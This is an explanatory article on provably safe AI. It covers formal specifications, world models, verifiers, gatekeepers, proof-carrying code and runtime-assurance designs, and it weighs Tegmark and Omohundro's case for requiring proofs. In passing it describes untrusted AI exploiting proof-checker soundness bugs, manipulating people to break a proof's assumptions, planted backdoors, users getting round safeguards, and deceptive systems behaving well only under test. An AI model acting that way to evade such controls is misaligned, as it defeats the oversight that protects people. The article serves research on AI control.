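# Provably safe AI: the case for and against requiring proofs that an advanced agent's behaviour stays safe

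## What a proof of safe behaviour says

Provably safe AI is an approach in which a powerful AI system may act, or run at all, only after a computer has checked a mathematical proof that the system will stay within stated limits. The approach grew out of formal verification, in which engineers prove that a mathematical model of a chip or program meets a precisely stated requirement. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes hardware that refuses to run software without such a proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs that combine a world model, a specification and a verifier.

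The hardest case is an agent that changes while it runs, by learning, rewriting its own code or building a successor. An agent has *behavioural invariance* if its behaviour stays within the limits at every step, including those after such a change.

### Specification, model and verifier

The *specification* is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, such as "The water in the tank never rises above 95 units". "The AI does no harm" can't serve as a specification until somebody defines harm in terms a computer can work with. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Without one, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs, while people mostly care about outcomes. The *verifier* is the procedure that establishes that the system meets the specification relative to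 the world model, or checks a proof of this supplied by someone else.

A proof of safe behaviour always depends on a model of the system's surroundings. If the surroundings behave as the model describes, the system meets the specification on every input the model allows.

A proof covers every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence. As *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* recounts, he allowed an exception for functions with only finitely many possible inputs, where trying all of them amounts to a proof. The exception seldom helps in practice, because the number of inputs grows so fast.

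In early 2026, AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean, a programming language and *proof assistant* (a program that checks every step of a formal proof). The agents then proved the new version correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026) reproduces one of the main theorems, which is that compressing any file smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. A hundred million tests would cover less than 3% of the roughly 4.3 billion possible four-byte files, and a negligible fraction of all the files the theorem covers.

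De Moura (2026), the system's chief architect, summed up the achievement in the talk *Lean* as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." The theorem is a little narrower than that, because it has the size limit and concerns only the round trip. A "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy it. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's official manual, The Lean Language Reference, warns users that whether a theorem has a valid proof is a separate question from what the theorem means. A computer can check the proof, but somebody still has to read the statement to know what was proved.

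### Invariants, and a water tank

An agent that runs for years takes more steps than anyone can list, so a proof about its behaviour has to cover all of them at once. The usual tool is an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. To prove one, an engineer has two obligations:

1. The condition holds in the first state.
2. If the condition holds in some state, it still holds after any step the system is permitted to take from there.

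This is mathematical induction. Every state the system can reach results from a sequence of steps from the start. The condition holds at the start and each step preserves it, so it holds in every reachable state. *Lecture 4*, a set of University of Washington course notes on the method, observes that the engineer has to think only about single steps, not whole histories.

Suppose a tank's water level must stay at or below 95 units. At each step, a controller reads the level, L. If L is at or below 90, the controller pumps in an amount a, which is at most 5. Otherwise, it pumps in nothing. Meanwhile, people may draw off any amount d. The level after the step is L′ = L + a − d, where a and d are never negative.

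*First state.* The operator fills the tank to 95 or less before switching the controller on.

Each step keeps L at or below 95. Suppose L ≤ 95. If L ≤ 90, then L′ ≤ 90 + 5 = 95. If 90 < L ≤ 95, then a = 0, so L′ ≤ L ≤ 95.

So the level never passes 95, whether the controller runs for ten steps or ten billion, and whatever the pattern of demand. The argument took two cases. It also took several things for granted:

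- The sensor is exact, and the level does not change between the reading and the pumping.
- No water enters except through the pump.
- The pump obeys. It never delivers more than the controller orders, and it stops when told to.
- The tank did start at or below 95.

Rain falling into an open tank at 95 would push the level over the limit, even though every step of the proof would still be correct. The specification also sets no minimum level, so a controller that never pumped would satisfy it while the tank ran dry.

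The model deliberately allows people to draw off any amount at any moment, though real demand would be far more regular. Engineers call a model an *overapproximation* if it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more, so that whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality. A world model is *sound* if it never excludes something that can really happen. The model above may well be sound for an indoor tank with one pipe, but it is unsound for the open tank because it leaves out the rain.

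### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound, in a related sense, if it never certifies a false claim, and *complete* if it certifies every true one. Safety depends on soundness. An incomplete verifier is less useful because it rejects some systems that are in fact safe.

The University of Washington notes give an example of this. A robot on a grid starts at (0, 5), and each move takes it one square north or diagonally southeast. It must keep out of a circle of radius 3 around the origin, and it always does. Yet a verifier that applies induction directly to the condition "the robot is outside the circle" will fail, because a step north from (0, −4), which is outside, leads to (0, −3), which is not. The robot can never reach (0, −4), but the second obligation covers every state in which the condition holds, whether or not the robot can reach it.

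The remedy is to prove the stronger claim that x + y is always at least 5. The sum starts at 5, a southeast move leaves it unchanged, and a north move adds 1. The whole circle lies below the line x + y = 5. Somebody had to think of that line, but checking that it works takes only a moment.

### Proof-carrying code and the trusted base

Proof-carrying code uses this difference in effort for security. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) introduced it for operating systems that have to run programs from untrusted sources, and *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out the general scheme. The recipient publishes a safety policy. The producer writes the program, finds a proof that it obeys the policy, and sends both. The recipient works out from the code itself which statement the proof has to establish, so the producer cannot substitute an easier one. The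 recipient then runs a simple checker on the proof. If the proof passes, the recipient can run the code any number of times without further checks. If the program contains a loop, the proof shows, as in the tank example, that a condition holds when the loop begins and that each pass preserves it.

The recipient does not need to trust the producer. Most tampering with the code or the proof makes the check fail, and Necula notes that if the check still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

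Proofs are attractive for AI safety because an AI system that nobody trusts could find them. Finding a proof may take ingenuity or an enormous search, but checking one is mechanical. Dalrymple and colleagues put the size of a proof checker at a few hundred lines of code.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a proof to mean what it appears to mean, including the checker, the specification, the models and the hardware. Designers of proof assistants try to keep the checker small. Lean has a minimal core, called the kernel, that only checks finished proofs. According to The Lean Language Reference, this prevents a bug in the much larger tools that search for proofs from making a false theorem pass.

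A small kernel can still contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar found a flaw that let a malicious program get Lean's kernel to accept a proof of anything. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, passed both the kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker. Nanoda had a different, unrelated flaw, and the release note for the repair, *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), explains that an attacker could write a forgery that exploited both. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within days and plan to support more independent checkers. That should help, since a forger would then need a flaw in every one, but de Moura warned that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." An untrusted AI that writes its own safety proofs might look for such flaws.

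Users can also enlarge the trusted base by accident. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof of the theorem in Lean. The proof uses an option that accepts the output of compiled code without checking it, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. It passes because the compiled code for one text-handling function disagrees with Lean's logical definition, not because of a fault in the kernel. A user who printed the proof's assumptions in Lean would see the added assumption that the compiled code is correct.

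The compression program shows how much a proof can achieve despite all this. Gopinathan removed the proofs from the code and had an AI agent attack it with machine-generated inputs. After more than 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code. It did find one in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program relies on and that is therefore part of the trusted base. It also found that a malformed archive could crash the program through the code that reads archive files, which nobody had written a proof for.

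### An action, a program, or every future version

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows the proof to cover either the AI system or only its output. For an agent that can change, one might prove three things safe, and they differ greatly in difficulty: a single proposed action, the agent's whole program, and every future version of the agent. Behavioural invariance requires proofs about the last two, and a proof about a single action is weaker.

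In the tank example, an action can be proved safe without knowing how the controller chose it. If the level is 88 and the controller proposes to add 5 units, the new level will be 93, which is safe. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system for AI agents built on this principle. To make a payment, an agent must attach a proof that the payment keeps total spending within, say, 2,000 euros. A trusted component called a *gatekeeper* lets an action through only if its proof passes the verifier. The guarantee holds even for a malicious agent, because it doesn't require proving anything about the agent.

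A proof that a single action is safe is weaker than a proof that the agent always behaves safely. Proving that today's payment is safe doesn't show that tomorrow's will be, or that the same agent would act safely with a bank account the gatekeeper does not control. If every action must pass the gatekeeper, the separate proofs combine by induction to show that the invariant always holds. The invariant is then a property of the agent and gatekeeper together, not of the agent alone.

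A proof about the whole program covers every action the program could choose, without relying on a gatekeeper. The induction for the tank was a proof of this type, and it worked because the controller follows a rule short enough to state in one sentence.

Suppose the controller can now change its own threshold h and largest dose m, which start at 90 and 5. The proof depends only on their sum, and it works unchanged for any controller with h + m ≤ 95. A controller that switched to a threshold of 92 and a dose of 3 would still be safe, but one that chose 92 and 5 could fill the tank to 97. A proof that covers every future version must therefore show that each permitted change to the program preserves h + m ≤ 95. This is another invariant, but its steps are changes to the program instead of changes in the water level.

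*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) studies agents of this sort, whose plans are diagrams of states and transitions and which learn by changing the diagram. These agents can verify the plan again after each change, or they can make only types of change already proven to preserve the property, which need no new check. For the tank, lowering the threshold or the dose is always a safe type of change, but raising either one requires a new check.

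## The argument for requiring proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful hardware to refuse any program that arrives without a proof of safety. Their case, with two additions from other researchers, runs roughly as follows:

1. No agent, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.
2. People can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it.
3. A powerful system without a proof of safety probably has flaws, and a more capable adversary will find them.
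4. Tests cannot make up for a missing proof, because they never cover every input and every future setting.
5. An agent that changes itself many times can turn a small risk per change into a large risk overall.
6. Therefore, nothing powerful should run without a proof.

The premise about tests comes from Dalrymple and colleagues, and the one about self-modification comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

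### What no agent can do

The argument starts from a premise that is true almost by definition, which is that no agent, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. Even a superintelligent agent could not find two even numbers with an odd sum. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to make harmful actions impossible in the same way. They write that a chip built to their design could not run unproved code, just as the universe could not contain a perpetual motion machine. A talk later that year, *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023), contrasted this kind of proof with the weaker kind that persuades a judge.

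But an agent might be able to break a proof's assumptions. A superintelligent controller could not overfill the water tank through a pump guarded by a gatekeeper, but it might talk a plumber into connecting a second pipe.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect advanced AI to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery and blackmail, so they want proofs to protect the systems around the AI as well as the AI itself. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The design software would not produce a virus it could not prove harmless, data centres would not run uncertified programs, DNA synthesis machines would reject the order, and drones would not fly. The attackers would have to get past all of these barriers. However, each barrier needs its own specification and world model, and critics doubt that anyone could write a sound model of what a new virus does in a human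 body.

### Checking without trust

The claim that people can check a proof without trusting its source has the strongest support. In Metamath, a language for formal proofs, checking time grows in proportion to the length of the proof, while the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore let AI write the code and the proof, but never the checker. A checker can have flaws, as Lean's kernel did, but repairing it is far easier than auditing everything it has checked.

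Someone still has to check that the proof establishes the right thing, so Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with AI helping them spot gaps. Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, she argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which are what people most need to understand and audit.

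### Does a missing proof mean a flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro support their third premise with Gödel's completeness theorem, which concerns first-order logic, the standard language of formal mathematics. By this theorem, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms, so a statement with no proof is false in at least one such structure. Since every computer has a finite number of states, they conclude that a safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may well discover how.

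For a finite machine with fully known rules, the conclusion is correct and does not depend on Gödel's results. Somebody could in principle trace every state the machine can reach from its starting state. They would either find a state that breaks the limit or have a complete list of states, which proves that none does.

However, a proof may exist even if nobody has found it. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has 2<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> possible states, a number about 2.4 billion digits long. Nobody could write out a proof that lists them all, and a shorter proof may not exist or may be too hard to find. A system can therefore be safe without anyone being able to prove it, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a system has a flaw just because nobody has a proof.

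An adversary also cannot exploit every flaw in practice. For example, a computer might admit anyone who enters a secret 128-bit key. Nobody can prove that intruders will never get in, because one might guess the key. But at a trillion guesses a second, trying every key would take about ten billion billion years. If guessing is the only way in, a superintelligence would do little better than anyone else. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves use theoretical cryptography as their model for secure hardware, and its theorems typically limit an attacker's chance of success rather than reduce it to zero.

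Experience supports the premise as a rule of thumb. Serious security holes have kept turning up even in basic, widely used programs such as ssh, which handles remote logins, and bash, which runs typed commands. Anyone facing a stronger adversary would be wise to assume that a large unproved program contains them too. Some evidence also suggests that proofs help. In a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, expert attackers spent a long time trying to break into systems built on formally verified components, including a crewed helicopter. According to Ammann, the components withstood the attacks.

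### The only path

The subtitle of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. The abstract calls it the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI, which is close to a tautology if only a proof counts as a guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro later argue that it is probably the only way to avoid existential risk, which is true only if every alternative would fail.

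The authors concede that the world might be safe without anyone checking a proof. But then people would have to act on beliefs and evidence, and a clever adversary can manipulate both. This is a good reason to distrust any evidence that the AI under examination could have influenced, but a weaker reason to dismiss barriers that don't depend on such evidence, such as never building the system.

In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligent AI, as Tangermann reported in *Bernie Sanders Proposes Banning Superintelligent AI and Imprisoning Developers for 20 Years* (2026). Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that ordinary politics can stop people with bad intentions from running AI on whatever hardware they can find. A ban would certainly face that problem, but so would their own plan, which requires every maker of powerful chips to adopt the same checks.

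Some supporters of requiring proofs say that people who favour other approaches should explain in detail how those approaches would guarantee success. Few alternatives could meet that standard. A fairer test would compare the total risk under each plan, including the risk that the proofs arrive too late or that some countries ignore the requirement.

### What tests leave out

Dalrymple and colleagues argue from the limits of testing, without relying on Gödel's theorems or a superhuman adversary. Developers test a model, hire people to attack it, and fix the bad behaviour they find, but plenty may remain even when the attackers find nothing more. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, yet users got round its safeguards within a day. Somebody could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret input, that is cryptographically hard to detect without the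 secret.

A good record is also weak evidence of how a system will behave when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate on similar roads is probably below one per million miles. But other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Powerful AI is likely to change its own surroundings a great deal, so its designers should expect unfamiliar conditions. A deceptive system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

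This argument is persuasive about tests, but proofs can also fail to cover future conditions. If the world model assumes courteous drivers, a proof that the car is safe no longer applies when they turn aggressive. A modeller can avoid this by leaving the drivers' behaviour open, just as the tank model left demand open. But staying parked may then be the only action that is provably safe whatever anyone else does.

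Dalrymple and colleagues also appeal to the history of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This history is a strong argument for understanding a system instead of only trying it out, but a weaker one for machine-checked proofs, since bridge builders made bridges safer without them.

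Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to meet exceptionally strict safety standards, and some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to bear the burden of proof, in the legal sense, for showing that a system is safe if it exceeds some threshold of risk or capability. An aircraft maker meets this burden with test flights, calculations and records of how parts have failed, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept empirical evidence, theoretical evidence or both. Someone could agree that developers should bear the burden and still think that tests might be enough to meet it. But Dalrymple and colleagues also claim that tests alone will not be enough for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or can act with some autonomy.

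### A thousand changes

Yudkowsky's argument concerns agents that rewrite themselves. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to its own program, and each keeps it safe with probability 0.999. If the failures are independent, the probability that all 1,000 changes keep it safe is

0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 0.37.

If each change to an agent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making it unsafe, the probability that it is still safe after 10,000 changes is about 0.00005. To keep the total risk over 1,000 changes below 1%, the agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per change.

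Proofs avoid this decay. The post introducing *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) explains that a proof is as strong as its axioms. If the axioms are true and the checker is sound, the thousandth theorem is as reliable as the first. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the whole trusted base is correct and stays correct as the agent changes. Then the probability that all 1,000 proved changes are safe is at least 99%, because they share a single 1% risk instead of each adding a new one.

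The figure of 0.37 depends heavily on the assumption that the changes are independent. If we know only that each change is safe with probability 0.999, the probability that all 1,000 are safe could be anywhere from 0 to 0.999. At one extreme, there is a 0.1% chance that the agent's method of approving changes is so flawed that every change is unsafe, and otherwise every change is safe, so the probability that all are safe is 0.999. At the other extreme, exactly one change is certain to be unsafe, and it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. Each change is still safe with probability 0.999, but the probability that all are safe is 0.

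The risk from each change might also fall as the agent becomes more competent. If it is 0.1% for the first change, a quarter of that for the second, a ninth for the third and so on, the total risk stays below 0.2% however many changes the agent makes. The agent might also find and repair its earlier mistakes, but a fault in the part of the program that judges changes could prevent the agent from recognising that fault, so the most important repairs are the least likely.

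Compounding gives a designer reason to seek evidence that the risk will not recur with every change, but it does not make disaster inevitable without proofs. Accordingly, Yudkowsky requires that the probability of catastrophe have no significant independent component for each self-modification. His post argues that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes that could cause a catastrophe, for instance by altering how the agent represents its goals. It recommends "something like mathematical reasoning" for particular types of change at some stages of development, when the agent is working inside the highly predictable environment of a computer chip. This is much narrower than a rule that every powerful system must have a proof.

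### Three different demands

People who favour provably safe AI may be asking for any of three things:

- Governments and companies should fund research into proofs.
- Proofs should be one safeguard among several.
- Nothing powerful should run without a proof.

The demand for funding needs only a reasonable chance that proofs will be useful. A commenter on the 2013 post doubted even this, arguing that advanced AI might take any of perhaps 10 billion forms, so research on one formal model would probably be wasted. The post had compared the work to chess, arguing that anyone who can't say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and has no hope of building a practical chess program. The commenter's objection is stronger against abstract models of self-modifying agents than against tools for proving software correct, which are useful whatever form AI takes.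 In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then director of Safeguarded AI, suggested a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from AI-assisted attacks.

Ammann thinks proofs belong in a wider portfolio of safety methods, so that some protection is available whenever dangerous AI arrives. Ammann also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which describes its own family of designs as a portfolio of complementary efforts. The 2026 plan for Safeguarded AI accordingly adds monitors that compare real events with the model's predictions, and backup controllers that can take over, neither of which would be needed if a proof were enough to ensure safety.

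Safeguarded AI was closer to the strictest demand when ARIA launched it in 2024. One purpose then was to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. In November 2025 Dalrymple reported that conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged, but that the programme would stop funding specialised AI to work with its tools, because general-purpose models would probably soon have the skills anyway. By May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved the £18 million meant for specialised AI into tools for modelling and proof, and now aims mainly to make society more resilient.

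Tegmark has stayed closest to the strict demand for proof, though with some variation. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro said that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons should never run a version that does not provably obey those requirements. In a talk that December, Tegmark was slightly more lenient, saying that AGI should be illegal without provable safety bounds, or "without quantitative safety bounds at least".

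Two years later, in a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark proposed not deploying the most powerful neural networks. People would instead use them to discover new algorithms, then have AI turn the discoveries into ordinary software with proofs. Tegmark argued that if a brilliant scientist worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the scientist at the controls. In recent tests by Tegmark's team, people wrote only the specification, and AI had to supply both the program and the proof. AI succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. By September 2026, Tegmark was calling for an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, as Cirrone reported in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (2026).

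People can easily defend the strictest demand with evidence that supports only the weaker ones. A verified firewall would be worth the research money, but it would not show that anybody can prove a general-purpose agent safe. A rule that nothing may run without a proof amounts to a ban on any system that nobody can prove safe.

### A licence that hardware enforces

The drug regulator had already been Tegmark and Omohundro's model in 2023. A company must satisfy government-appointed experts that a new drug meets safety standards before selling it, and they would require the same of any potentially harmful AI. Their scheme has four parts:

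1. Society agrees on safety standards, and experts turn them into formal specifications that are stricter for riskier systems.
2. A developer supplies each program with a proof that it meets the relevant specification.
3. Chips and operating systems check the proof, and refuse to run the program if it fails.
4. Further formal rules control how anyone may change the standards, for example by a vote.

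Proof requirements would begin with nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, then extend to the chips that run advanced AI, the factories that make them and their supply chains. The law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in a check that programs are licensed. Unlike an unlicensed drug, which still works when somebody takes it, an unlicensed program would not start, even for a malicious user who had downloaded a freely available model.

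The comparison with drugs is a stronger argument for licensing than for proofs. Drug regulators rely on clinical trials, which give statistical evidence from a sample of patients, and they approve many medicines with known side effects. Tegmark's fallback of quantitative bounds fits that practice well, as does a suggestion by Dalrymple and colleagues that society could set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size and require developers to stay below it. Shibu (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also wants an approval system for AI modelled on the FDA. Such a regulator could demand proofs, but it could also license systems based on tests.

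Automatic enforcement would leave less room for bribery and carelessness, but also for judgement. A human inspector can report a danger that the rules overlooked, whereas a chip that checks proofs would run any program that met the specification, even a dangerous one. The amendment rules are meant to deal with such gaps, but somebody has to notice a gap first. Chips already in use would also still run any program their owners gave them.

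## How an AI's actions can be checked before they take effect

A gatekeeper checks each action an AI proposes, whereas a chip that checks a program's proof before starting it approves or rejects the whole program once. In the designs that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the verifier must approve every output before it can affect the world.

### One plan, from proposal to pump

Suppose an AI takes over the water tank, whose level must still never pass 95 units. The sensor is no longer exact. It shows 60 units but may be wrong by up to 1 unit either way. The drain removes between 2 and 3 units at each step. The AI proposes to add 5 units at each of the next 10 steps.

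| Part | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| AI | The sensor reading and the task | A plan, with a proof that it is safe |
| World model | A level and a dose | Every level that could follow |
| Specification | The levels a plan could lead to | "Acceptable" if none is above 95 |
| Verifier | The plan, the proof, the world model and the specification | "Proved" or "not proved" |
| Gatekeeper | The plan and the verifier's answer | Orders to the pump, or a refusal |

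In the world model, a dose of 5 raises the level by between 2 and 3. The true level starts between 59 and 61, so after n steps it lies between 59 + 2n and 61 + 3n. After 10 steps it could be anywhere from 79 to 91, and the plan passes. After 12 steps it could be anywhere from 83 to 97, so the gatekeeper refuses a 12-step plan.

The AI's proof can be a list of ranges: 59–61, 61–64, 63–67 and so on up to 79–91. The verifier checks that the first range covers every level consistent with the reading, that each later range covers everything that could follow from the one before, and that no range goes above 95. If the AI makes a range too narrow, one of these checks fails, so the verifier doesn't need to trust the AI.

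An 11-step plan also passes under this model, with a highest level of 94. But the model treats each step as a single change. If the pump delivers its whole dose before the drain opens, the level could briefly reach 93 during the tenth step and 96 during the eleventh. Under a more detailed model, the 10-step plan would therefore still pass, but the 11-step plan would fail.

Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition is more general. It replaces the plan with a *policy*, a rule that picks the next action based on everything the AI has observed and done so far. A fixed plan is a policy that ignores its observations. The specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of policy and world model, such as the probability that no accident happens. The verifier calculates this number, or a range that contains it, and the system qualifies if the result is within the permitted limits.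 For the tank, the number is 1 if no possible level passes 95, and 0 otherwise.

A refusal can also help the AI improve its plan. In ARIA's original plan for Safeguarded AI, Dalrymple wanted the checking software to return an error message or a counterexample when a proof failed. For the 12-step plan, the counterexample is a tank that starts at 61 and loses only 2 units at each step. The AI could then try 12 doses of 4 units, which would raise the level to at most 85.

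*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) sketches a similar gate for agents built on large language models. Each type of action has a precondition and a postcondition, both written in Lean. The system checks the precondition before the action and the postcondition after it. It also requires each action to start from the state in which the previous one ended. Only the precondition check can prevent irreversible harm, because the postcondition check comes after the action.

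### Known and unknown probabilities

The tank's world model gives a range for the drain but not the probability of each value. Suppose engineers also know from maintenance records that the pump delivers a double dose, at random, in one step out of 1,000. The model then has to combine this known probability with a range whose probabilities are unknown.

Dalrymple and colleagues' world model returns a *set* of probability distributions. If the drain removes 2 units, the level rises by 3 with probability 0.999 and by 8 with probability 0.001. If the drain removes 3 units, the level rises by 2 or by 7, with the same probabilities. The set contains one such distribution for every amount the drain might remove, and the model doesn't assign probabilities to these distributions. Researchers call uncertainty with known probabilities *Bayesian* and uncertainty without them *Knightian*, after the economist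 Frank Knight.

The verifier has to use the worst case in the set, which for the 10-step plan is a tank that starts at 61 and a drain that removes only 2 units at each step. In that case, a single double dose takes the level to 96. The probability of at least one double dose in 10 steps is 1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 1%. The verifier can therefore guarantee only that the chance of overflow is at most about 1%. Whether that is acceptable depends on the specification.

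Assigning probabilities to everything can understate a plan's risk if the assumptions behind them lack evidence. Suppose an engineer assumes, for simplicity, that the drain removes a random amount between 2 and 3 at each step, with every value equally likely and each step independent of the others. Ignoring double doses, a 12-step plan that starts at 61 would then exceed the limit with a probability of only about 1 in 117,000. But a partly blocked drain might remove exactly 2 units every time, and then the same plan would certainly exceed the limit. The calculated probability is so small because the engineer assumed independence without evidence.

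Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour the same way. They doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable, since such a model would amount to an AGI. Instead, the world model can list a range of things each person might do, and the verifier can approve only plans that are safe for all of them. If the range is very wide, few useful plans may pass, as with the self-driving car whose only safe option was to stay parked.

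The verifier also has to check that the plan is safe across the whole range. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a gate that uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver approves an action if the current state, the action and the safety rules can all hold together. This works if the state is fully known, but with an uncertain drain the solver would approve the 12-step plan because the level *could* stay below 95. A sound gate has to search for a case where the plan breaks the rules, and approve the plan only if there is none.

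### What a refusal means

A refusal means only that the verifier has no proof that a plan is safe. The 12-step plan, for example, would probably have been safe, because with a typical drain of 2.5 units the level would have ended near 90.

Better models and measurements can reduce the number of safe plans that the gatekeeper refuses, but for some types of plan they can't reduce it to zero. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI that submits programs in a language able to express any computation. The rule is that a program must never open a certain safe, and the gatekeeper admits a program only with a certificate that a machine can check. Now consider this program:

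*Search through all possible certificates for one that proves this program safe. On finding one, open the safe.*

Suppose a program searches for a certificate of its own safety and, if it finds one, opens a safe it is meant to leave shut. If a valid certificate existed, the program would eventually find it and open the safe, so the gatekeeper would have certified an unsafe program. A sound gatekeeper therefore has no certificate for this program. The search never ends and the safe stays shut, so the program is safe, but the gatekeeper can never approve it. Pérez-Acle proves that every sound gatekeeper of this kind fails to approve infinitely many safe programs.

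If programs may run for at most a million steps, a checker can find out whether one will open a safe by running it in isolation for that long. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any checker that finished early enough for the program to do this would be wrong about it. A much faster checker must therefore sometimes make mistakes or give no answer, and a safe gatekeeper refuses to run a program when the checker gives no answer.

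These results matter less in practice than they may seem to. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. The difficult programs are contrived. An untrusted AI might well write them, but they would only be refused.

Developers can also decide in advance which plans they need and choose a form that is easy to check. The plans for the tank are short lists of doses, so the verifier can always use simple arithmetic to determine whether a plan is safe. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs that it can prove safe, so programmers have to write theirs in a form it can check.

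### Short plans and a way back

Although the gatekeeper refuses 12 doses as a single plan, the AI may still be able to deliver them all. Suppose the gatekeeper approves 10 doses first, and the drain removes 2.5 units at each step, so the level rises from 60 to 85. Before taking a new reading, the AI could predict only that the level would be between 79 and 91. The reading narrows that range to between 84 and 86. Two more doses could then raise the level to 92 at most, so the gatekeeper approves them.

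Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving AI systems for limited periods in the same way. At the end of each period, a system that does not pass verification again must shut down or switch to a safe mode. Proofs about short periods are easier to find, and they leave less time for the world model to go wrong. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 10 steps holds in reality with a probability of at least 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or 99%. For 1,000 steps the figure falls to 37%, as in Yudkowsky's example of 1,000 self-modifications. Dividing 1,000 steps into 100 short plans helps if the new readings reveal mistakes in time to correct them. Otherwise the figure stays at 37%, because the system still takes all 1,000 steps.

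Short plans can also lead to a state from which no action is sure to keep the level within the limit. Suppose the pump is slow to stop, and still delivers 5 units at each of the two steps after it is ordered to stop. It is running, and the level may be as high as 88. A gatekeeper that checks only the next step would let the level rise to 91 and then 94, because both are below the limit. It would then order the pump to stop, but the level could still rise to 97 and then 100.

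In the *Simplex architecture*, a design from control engineering, a powerful but unproved *advanced controller* normally runs the system, and a simpler *baseline controller* can take over. A decision module allows the advanced controller's command only if it would leave the system *recoverable*, meaning that the baseline controller could keep the system safe from then on. This design doesn't require a proof that the advanced controller would stay safe if left alone.

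In the original design, engineers had to prove the baseline controller safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed this requirement. Their version works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes the next command.
2. The baseline controller adds a backup plan to follow it.
3. The decision module checks whether the command and the backup plan together would keep the system safe for ever, whatever disturbances the model allows.
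4. If so, the module stores the backup plan and carries out the command. If not, it carries out the next command from the backup plan that it stored earlier.

In the tank with the slow pump, suppose the level may be as high as 85. The advanced controller proposes to pump for one more step, and the backup plan is to stop the pump after that. The level could rise to 88, then 91, then 94 before it falls, so the module accepts. At the next step, the same proposal could raise the level to 91, then 94, then 97. The module rejects it and orders the pump to stop, as the stored plan requires, so the level peaks at 94 or lower.

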